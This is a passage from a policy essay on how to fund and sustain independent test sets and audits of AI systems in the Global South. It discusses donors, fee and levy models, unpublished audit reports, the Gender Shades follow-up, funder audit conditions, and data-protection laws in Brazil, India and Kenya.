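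The World Bank wants this project to succeed, even though it doesn't sell chatbots, and the Malawian government may end up running the services built on it. The statistical office would be well suited to keep a hidden test set because its statisticians already hold confidential survey answers and know how to draw a sample. However, they would still be testing their own government's services.

Other governments are also focusing on building models. In July 2026, Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined the GSMA, an association of mobile network operators, in an initiative to build AI models for Africa (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). Brazil has committed about $4.25 billion to AI through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than half of 1 percent of it goes to oversight and governance. That share could still be as much as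 $21 million, over twice what the Lacuna Fund had received from all its donors by 2023. A tiny share of a national AI plan could therefore maintain many test sets.

### Companies that pay to test their own products

The World Bank calls private investment in the training-data industry negligible in low- and middle-income countries. It counted $32 billion of venture capital in the industry by 2023, 56 percent of it in the United States, 17 percent in China and 3 percent in India.

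AI companies are now giving more attention to neglected languages. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a partnership worth $200 million, about 21 times what the Lacuna Fund had received by 2023. An auditor of health chatbots in Hausa or Telugu would want to test Anthropic's Claude models, among other systems, so anyone who uses the partnership's money for evaluation will be examining one of their own funders.

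That September, a wider group jointly committed to the goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, Lelapa AI and India's Bhashini. One of their four areas of work is testing, with benchmarks that "measure real gains against the global goal".

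This is one of the few large initiatives to treat testing as separate work, but many of the signatories build the systems to be tested and could favour languages in which their products already do well. The announcement included no funding amounts and left the coalition's structure and governance to be settled over the following year. The signatories could use that year to hand the tests to people who don't build models. Companies would pay into a common fund but have no say over the questions, no early access to them and no power to block publication.

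### Masakhane's volunteers

Masakhane began as a grassroots network, and one of its researchers, Tajuddeen Gwadabe, told Devex that the people who annotate data, build models and evaluate translations are all important contributors. A network like this can rely on members to donate their time for testing, and members without a product to sell have no reason to hide a bad result.

Volunteers are less reliable for upkeep. If five volunteers look after a test set and each has a 70 percent chance of staying on from one year to the next, there is a 40 percent chance that none of them will be left after five years. Anyone who can correct Luganda transcripts and run a server can probably find paid work, and a speaker who wants her recording removed can't wait until a volunteer has time.

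Donor funding now allows Masakhane to hire staff. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* reported that Masakhane was in talks to become a research hub, and the Masakhane African Languages Hub now awards grants alongside Microsoft and Google.org. Having staff should make Masakhane's work last longer, but paying them also makes it depend on companies whose products its members may want to audit.

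### The Demographic and Health Surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys show the risk of relying on one funder for a shared resource. Since 1984, interviewers have visited households in about 90 countries to ask about births, child deaths, illness and other topics. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was the main funder. National statistics offices usually did the fieldwork with help from an American contractor, and researchers anywhere could apply to use the records for free.

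The US government ended the programme in February 2025, while it was dismantling USAID. Surveys stopped partway through, and new researchers could no longer get access to the data. Interim funding from the Gates Foundation later allowed some of the work to resume.

Auditors depend on data like this, even though the surveys weren't designed for AI. They can use it to find out what share of rural women own a phone, and so how many people a phone-only sample will miss. They can also use it to get the correct answers to test questions, as with most of the Nigerian questions in *NaijaFacts*, whose answers came from a survey report. If nobody repeats a survey, a chatbot can go on giving an old child-mortality rate, and auditors will have no newer figure to check it against.

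Replacing one big funder with another leaves much of the risk in place. The Gates Foundation also pays for LINGUA Africa, the Malawi project and CLEAR Global's benchmarks. It funded the 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages that *Africa Pushes to Include Its Languages in the AI Revolution* describes as the largest known dataset of African languages. If the foundation changed its priorities, most of this work could stop at once. The Lacuna Fund had the opposite weakness, because its donors were varied but all relied on one office.

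### Esethu's plan to live on fees

Lelapa AI hoped to do without grants. Its Esethu licence charges companies from outside Africa for commercial use. In Lelapa's announcement, *A Global First*, Shikwambane (2025) says the fees will create a "self-sustaining ecosystem". Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand Lelapa's isiXhosa dataset from ten hours to 893 in a year.

They assume that fees in the first month equal 1 percent of what the dataset cost to make, and that monthly fees then rise by 20 percent each quarter. The year's income is easy to add up:

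- fees = 3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) = 16.1 percent of the original cost
- new speech at the original cost per hour = 16.1 percent of 10 hours = 1.6 hours

The dataset would therefore reach 11.6 hours. Getting to 893 hours would take about 550 times as much money. In the first month alone, fees would have to exceed five times the cost of the original dataset.

Even under more generous assumptions, the dataset would fall far short of the projected 893 hours. It would reach 11.7 hours if licence fees also grew in proportion to its size, or about 14 if they rose by 20 percent every month instead of every quarter. Recording could become cheaper with practice, but the cost per hour would have to fall by more than 99 percent to reach 893 hours. Rajab and colleagues mention no outside grant or saving on that scale, and they expect to employ up to four full-time transcribers and record 700 speakers.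 The original eight speakers recorded an hour and a quarter each. At that rate 700 people would produce 875 hours, so the projection assumes about as much recording from each speaker as before. Rajab and colleagues report no actual licence income, and they call the growth "approximately 50fold", although 893 hours is about 89 times the original ten.

The projection is almost certainly wrong, but the assumed fees would still be useful. Income equal to 16 percent of the original cost could pay for a good deal of testing. The dataset's test portion is only 40 minutes long and has two speakers, and another 1.6 hours would more than triple its length. Upkeep is harder to fund this way because the commercial agreement reserves all proceeds for producing further datasets. A strict reading would rule out spending them on hosting the old dataset or correcting its labels.

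### Paying for the years after the grant

Grant-makers could do more to fund upkeep without finding new money. If a funder held back a fifth of a $120,000 grant and paid it out over the following five years, the dataset would have $4,800 a year, enough to cover the yearly renewal in the speech-test budget above. It wouldn't cover the steward, but ten datasets could share one for $1,500 each, provided a second organisation kept copies in case the steward's organisation closed. After five years, the dataset would need another source of funding.

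An endowment is an invested sum whose returns cover running costs. It protects a steward from donors' changing interests and from governments that dislike an audit, but it is expensive to set up. At a yearly payout of 4 percent, an annual budget of $150,000 needs an endowment of $3.75 million, about 40 percent of everything the Lacuna Fund is known to have invested. That money could not be spent on tests for the hundreds of languages that have none. The trustees might also keep maintaining an outdated test because they can afford to.

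Public funding can be larger than other funding and last for decades, as it does for a census. It suits datasets in languages that no company will pay for. But a finance ministry can cut it in a bad year, or a minister can cut it in retaliation for an embarrassing audit. If an audit office or a university held the test set, and parliament approved the money several years ahead, retaliation would be slower and more visible, but still possible.

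Fees raise money from those who use the data. Twenty vendors each paying $7,500 a year for access to a scoring server would cover the same $150,000. But fees favour languages with rich customers. Vendors might pay for a Hindi test and ignore one in Santali, whose speakers are more likely to be badly served. Fees can also price out independent auditors, so the steward should charge only vendors, although it would then depend on income from companies whose failures it exposes.

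The fairest source is probably a levy on deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, because they create the need for tests. A charge of 0.5 percent on $30 million of AI contracts would raise $150,000, and the income would grow as more systems came into use. But a government would have to pass the levy and collect it, and in many countries the government is itself the largest deployer, so it would have a strong incentive to exempt its own police force or welfare office. The levy would also miss free chatbots, because a clinic that uses one signs no contract to tax. Unless the law sends the money straight to an independent steward, the treasury may spend it on something else.

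## What turns an audit finding into a consequence

A levy or an endowment can pay to maintain a test set, but nobody has to act on what auditors find with it. Good local data does not seem to be enough for accountability. Birhane and colleagues looked at audits by journalists, regulators and campaign groups as well as academic studies, and found it fairly uncommon for an agency to explain itself, fix its system or face a penalty as a result.

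### Two reports that nobody released

Eticas had broad access to data for its audit of a South American child-welfare scoring system and found serious flaws. It delivered its report in March 2020 to the ministry responsible for social and family policy. Neither the ministry nor the funder that had asked for the audit published the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard can't say whether the ministry adopted any of the recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children.

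The ministry may have made changes in private. Its funder could act as a forum in Bovens's sense, because it could ask questions and withhold money. But parents, judges and journalists had no report to use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's account doesn't name the country either, so families there can't know that the findings concern their children.

In 2020 and 2021, Eticas also audited an algorithm that a Latin American country's public employment service used to match job seekers with vacancies. The auditors had the full registration and matching records for 2018 to 2020, covering more than 25,000 job seekers, and examined bias, explainability and accountability. Nobody has released that report either. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the audit's scope but not its findings.

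A published audit from Spain shows the kind of information the public may be missing. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with middling salaries the agency shortlisted women at 79 percent of the rate for men, just below the American four-fifths threshold. The overall gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. These findings don't show how public employment services in Latin America treat job seekers there.

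When commissioning bodies can read audit reports before deciding whether to publish them, the public record will probably look too favourable. Suppose auditors find serious flaws in ten of 20 systems, and the commissioning bodies publish nine of the ten mild reports and three of the ten serious ones. Readers will see 12 reports and conclude that a quarter of systems have serious flaws, when half do. Two audits fit this pattern, though they are too few to establish it. The Inter-American Development Bank published the Robot Laura audit, but the child-welfare audit, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider more alarming, was not released.

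### Thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed 13 AI systems with FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ. The systems included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a tool for estimating coffee yields in Uganda, crop mapping in Telangana, and a chatbot giving farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call these light-touch assessments and don't count them as audits.

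The assessors had the access they needed because the teams volunteered their documentation, code, training data and models. Local experts joined the discussions, and most systems were at an early stage, when changes are easy to make. For the coffee tool, the assessors recommended balancing men and women better in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. For the landslide system, they recommended adding population and construction data, because a map based only on past records won't show where people have since built houses.

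Teams that followed all this advice did not gain a certificate, an advantage in bidding for contracts, credit with a regulator or easier access to funding. According to the assessors' own guide, improvements depend on each team's commitment and resources. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the assessments helped teams to take concrete action, but they don't report how many recommendations the teams adopted. Their evidence shows that teams had little outside incentive to act, but it doesn't show that they did nothing. Teams that volunteer for scrutiny are also probably more willing to change than most.

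Several organisations supplied the farming chatbot's data, models and services, and the assessors asked who would be responsible for bad advice once it reached a farmer. Unless the partners settle that, a farmer who loses a crop to bad advice may have nobody to hold to account, even if the test data is good.

### What companies did after Gender Shades

Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) is the best-known evidence that an audit can change products. In August 2018, they repeated the Gender Shades test on new versions of the three classifiers that the original paper had named, and on products from Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named. They used the same portraits of members of parliament, which Buolamwini had not yet shared with any company.

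| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 (percent) | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 (percent) | Error on everyone, August 2018 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

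The improvements are far too large to be chance, and the named companies made them within months. It is less certain that public naming caused them. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, the companies that weren't named, so they couldn't tell whether those two had improved just as fast from a worse start. Even with those results, two companies would be a small comparison group.

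Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies privately on 19 December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, only about two weeks after the first major newspaper article, so it had probably begun work before the public knew, though it did know that publication was coming. The study is therefore good evidence for the whole procedure of a private warning, a deadline, publication and a second test, but it can't separate the effect of each step.

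The second test mattered because IBM had also run its own copy of it and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the cases in which its classifier was at least 99 percent confident. Readers could learn how much difference that choice made only because an independent auditor still had the portraits.

Publicly naming a ministry probably works less well than naming a company. Microsoft's customers could move to IBM, and each company knew the others had seen the same results, but a family scored by a child-welfare model can't switch to another ministry. Companies may also fix only the problems an audit found, which could explain why Face++ later did so badly on Indian women candidates. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested face recognition on cricketers from several countries and reports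 that every system still did worse on women from the Global South. Its dataset contains few women, however, because cricket is male-dominated.

### The funded-demand argument

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare outside the West because nobody with power over a deployed system has to commission one. In their view, this lack of demand also causes the shortage of skills. Demand has to come first because people learn to audit when somebody pays for audits.

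Small teams completed the audits on what they call modest budgets, which suggests that neither cost nor technical difficulty explains the gap. A development bank, an aid agency or a United Nations programme chose to pay for each project; no law or funding rule required any of them. An estimated $350 million to $600 million a year for AI in development comes mainly from about a dozen institutions, and to the teams' knowledge, none makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. The World Bank's environmental and social rules for borrowers don't mention AI.

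They want funders to put five conditions into their agreements:

- An independent evaluation in proportion to the system's power over people, paid for from within the deployment budget.
- A focus on what happens to those people, with communities and local experts involved.
- Checks on AI risk within the funder's existing reviews of grantees and programmes.
- A contractual duty to publish, agreed before anyone knows the findings.
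- Spending on open tools and tests that don't depend on one vendor.

Their best precedent comes from medicine. In 2005, medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials in advance if they wanted to publish the results. Registrations on the main American register tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, in which the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 percent before mandatory registration to 8 percent after it. Other changes in how researchers ran trials may explain some of that fall. The increase in registrations is better evidence for their argument, because it shows how quickly people comply when refusing means losing something they want.

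The argument about demand is persuasive for systems that donors fund, but a firm that works on commission can't show from its own record that audits in general depend on commissions, because every audit it has done had a client. Open local data lets people audit systems without waiting for a powerful institution to ask. LibTech India's wage study and the audit that tested face tools on Indian election candidates both relied on public data.

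Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint" elsewhere in their paper, which seems to contradict the claim that capacity isn't the root problem. Both claims can be true if the first is about the staff who act on findings and the second is about auditors. Money can attract auditors fairly quickly, but a funding clause won't give a welfare office enough caseworkers to act on a finding.

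### Objections to audit conditions

The proposal would help its authors' business, since Eticas sells audits. The claim that audits are cheap also comes from the seller, and the paper includes no prices. A funder could reduce this conflict of interest by inviting open bids, publishing what each audit costs and changing auditors every few years. The team whose system is being audited should not choose the auditor, because it has an incentive to hire a lenient one.

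Funders can also have reason to keep an audit private, since a programme officer who chose to back a system may not welcome proof that it fails. The child-welfare audit was the kind of funder-led scrutiny that Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend, and the public still didn't get the report. The duty to publish would have to bind the funder as well as the grantee, perhaps by letting the auditor release the report after 90 days even if either objects.

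Funders' conditions can also weaken local control. A foundation in Seattle or London might require test results broken down by race where caste or ethnicity matters more, prefer auditors it already knows, and accept reports only in English. Organisations that promote African control of AI already depend on outside money. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), Canadian and British public funders pay for the centre's two main projects, an African observatory and an international index of responsible AI. The funders could end these projects, though their funding doesn't show that they dictate the centre's conclusions.

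Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise the danger and say that the regions where systems operate must build and keep the capacity to evaluate them. As a practical division, the donor could require only an audit that the public can read, and a national audit office or a university consortium could choose the auditor, the groups to compare and the standard. Donor conditions still wouldn't apply to a camera system that a city buys with its own taxes.

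The most serious objection concerns data. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Galdón-Clavell cites a study that found published audits from only 5 percent of the employers covered, and 96 percent of those audits reported passing results. The tools may have passed, but employers with bad results may not have published them. The required audits also test overall selection rates, which can hide the kind of gap that appeared at mid-range salaries in Barcelona.

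An audit requirement would be easier still to satisfy where test data is scarce. Suppose a system fails for 5 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, and a certificate requires only that the auditor find no statistically significant gap. With 50 people from each group, the system would pass more than 80 percent of the time, and its vendor would have no reason to pay for a larger test. A funder should therefore specify the groups and the minimum sample, and pay for the test set too. Setting aside 2 percent of the lower estimate of donors' annual spending would provide $7 million a year, enough for about 60 speech tests at the $112,000 each estimated earlier for five years of building and upkeep.

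### Contracts, courts and registers

Governments have the most power over a vendor before signing a contract. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want public buyers to require relevant tests, independent evaluation, incident reports and clear liability. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) adds that the buyer should get records of changes to the system and be able to leave the vendor without losing essential data or services.

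The employment agency in Barcelona had no such terms when it used TalentClue, a commercial platform, to search for candidates. The vendor disclosed neither how the platform matched people to jobs nor any fairness tests of its own. The agency kept no record of the candidates each search left out, so the auditor couldn't check whether the platform had overlooked some groups. No outside dataset can supply those records, but a contract could have required the vendor to save them from the first day.

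A contract clause only helps if the buyer is willing to use it. Telangana's officials, who refused to release Samagra Vedika's code and data, probably wouldn't demand an embarrassing test from the vendor. The contract could give the state's audit office its own right to test the system.

Courts can force an unwilling agency to hand over records, as in Buenos Aires, but that case took almost three years from the first challenge to the appeals court's ruling. Whoever brings a case also has to know about the system, afford a lawyer and show enough harm to persuade a judge to look further. AI regulators might act sooner, but the newest ones mostly work on other problems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the international network of AI safety institutes has only two members from the Global South, Kenya and Singapore. They also report that the institutes focus on the most advanced models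 rather than on welfare or policing software already in use.

A public register at least lets people find out which systems exist. GobLab, the Chilean university laboratory that has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models, maintains a repository of the algorithms the state uses. It publishes summaries of its assessments rather than full reports, so other auditors can learn that somebody examined a model but can't fully check the work. Amsterdam and Helsinki also publish registers, and Britain has a standard form for public bodies to describe their systems.

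A register could do more if it listed audits when they begin, as medical registers do for trials. Each entry would give the system, the body that commissioned the audit, the auditor and the planned publication date. If the child-welfare audit had been listed this way in 2019, anyone could have seen in 2020 that its report was overdue. Listing audits would cost very little and expose no child's data, though an agency could avoid it by calling the work something other than an audit.

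### What the law requires in Brazil, India and Kenya

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024. The bill would require algorithmic impact assessments for high-risk systems, including software for selecting people in civil-service and university entrance exams, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). A new supervisory system could set rules, inspect and impose penalties in sectors without their own regulator. A researcher told Brasil de Fato that the controls were only partly sufficient because many rules had become good-practice recommendations. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, wants the bill to require a preliminary risk assessment of every system.

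An impact assessment can also fall well short of an audit. If a company assesses its own product and files the result privately, the public learns no more than it did from the child-welfare report.

None of this is law yet. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but did not (law firm TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026). Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections, and the bill was still before the Chamber in early November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). A separate consumer bill that would provide for audits against algorithmic discrimination passed the science and technology committee in June (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). For now, the closest thing Brazil has to a general audit law is the data-protection authority's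 power to audit automated decisions when a company claims trade secrecy.

In India and Kenya, the nearest equivalents are also in data-protection law. India's 2023 act lets the government designate certain large or risky users of personal data, which must then appoint an independent auditor and undergo regular audits. Those audits check compliance with the act, but most of the act's duties have not yet taken effect. Kenya's 2019 act requires an impact assessment before any data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, and allows the data commissioner to audit organisations' systems.

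Neither act requires anyone to measure whether a system fails one group more often than another, or to publish the result. A Kenyan company could handle every voice recording lawfully while its speech recogniser failed half of its Dholuo-speaking customers. A regulator using its audit powers to detect this would need Dholuo test recordings.

### A fair score for the wrong objective

A system can also pass a demanding fairness test and still do harm if the institution chose a bad goal for it. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe an algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a substitute for how much care they needed. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with similar illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A better measure of need would have raised the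 share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

An auditor who checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could have approved it. The child-welfare model had a similar fault, since it predicted entry into a protection programme rather than mistreatment. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this danger "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, auditors measure how well the system predicts it, and the audit makes the choice look authoritative to the public.

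They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it, who bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions. Asking who bears the errors can expose costs that error rates miss. Suppose software wrongly refuses ration cards to 2 percent of eligible families in every caste. It treats the castes equally, but if a million eligible families apply, 20,000 have to appeal. If each loses two days' work at 400 rupees a day, together they lose 16 million rupees correcting the state's mistakes.

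Auditors have no mandate to decide what a welfare policy should aim for, and a report that mixes measurements with the auditor's politics would be easy to dismiss. An auditor can instead show how far a substitute measure departs from the policy's stated goal, and leave a parliament or a court to judge whether the difference is acceptable. Showing this requires data on the goal. The researchers who examined the American algorithm could compare patients' costs with their illnesses. In a country where hospitals keep only billing records, an auditor would first have to find out how sick a sample of the patients were.
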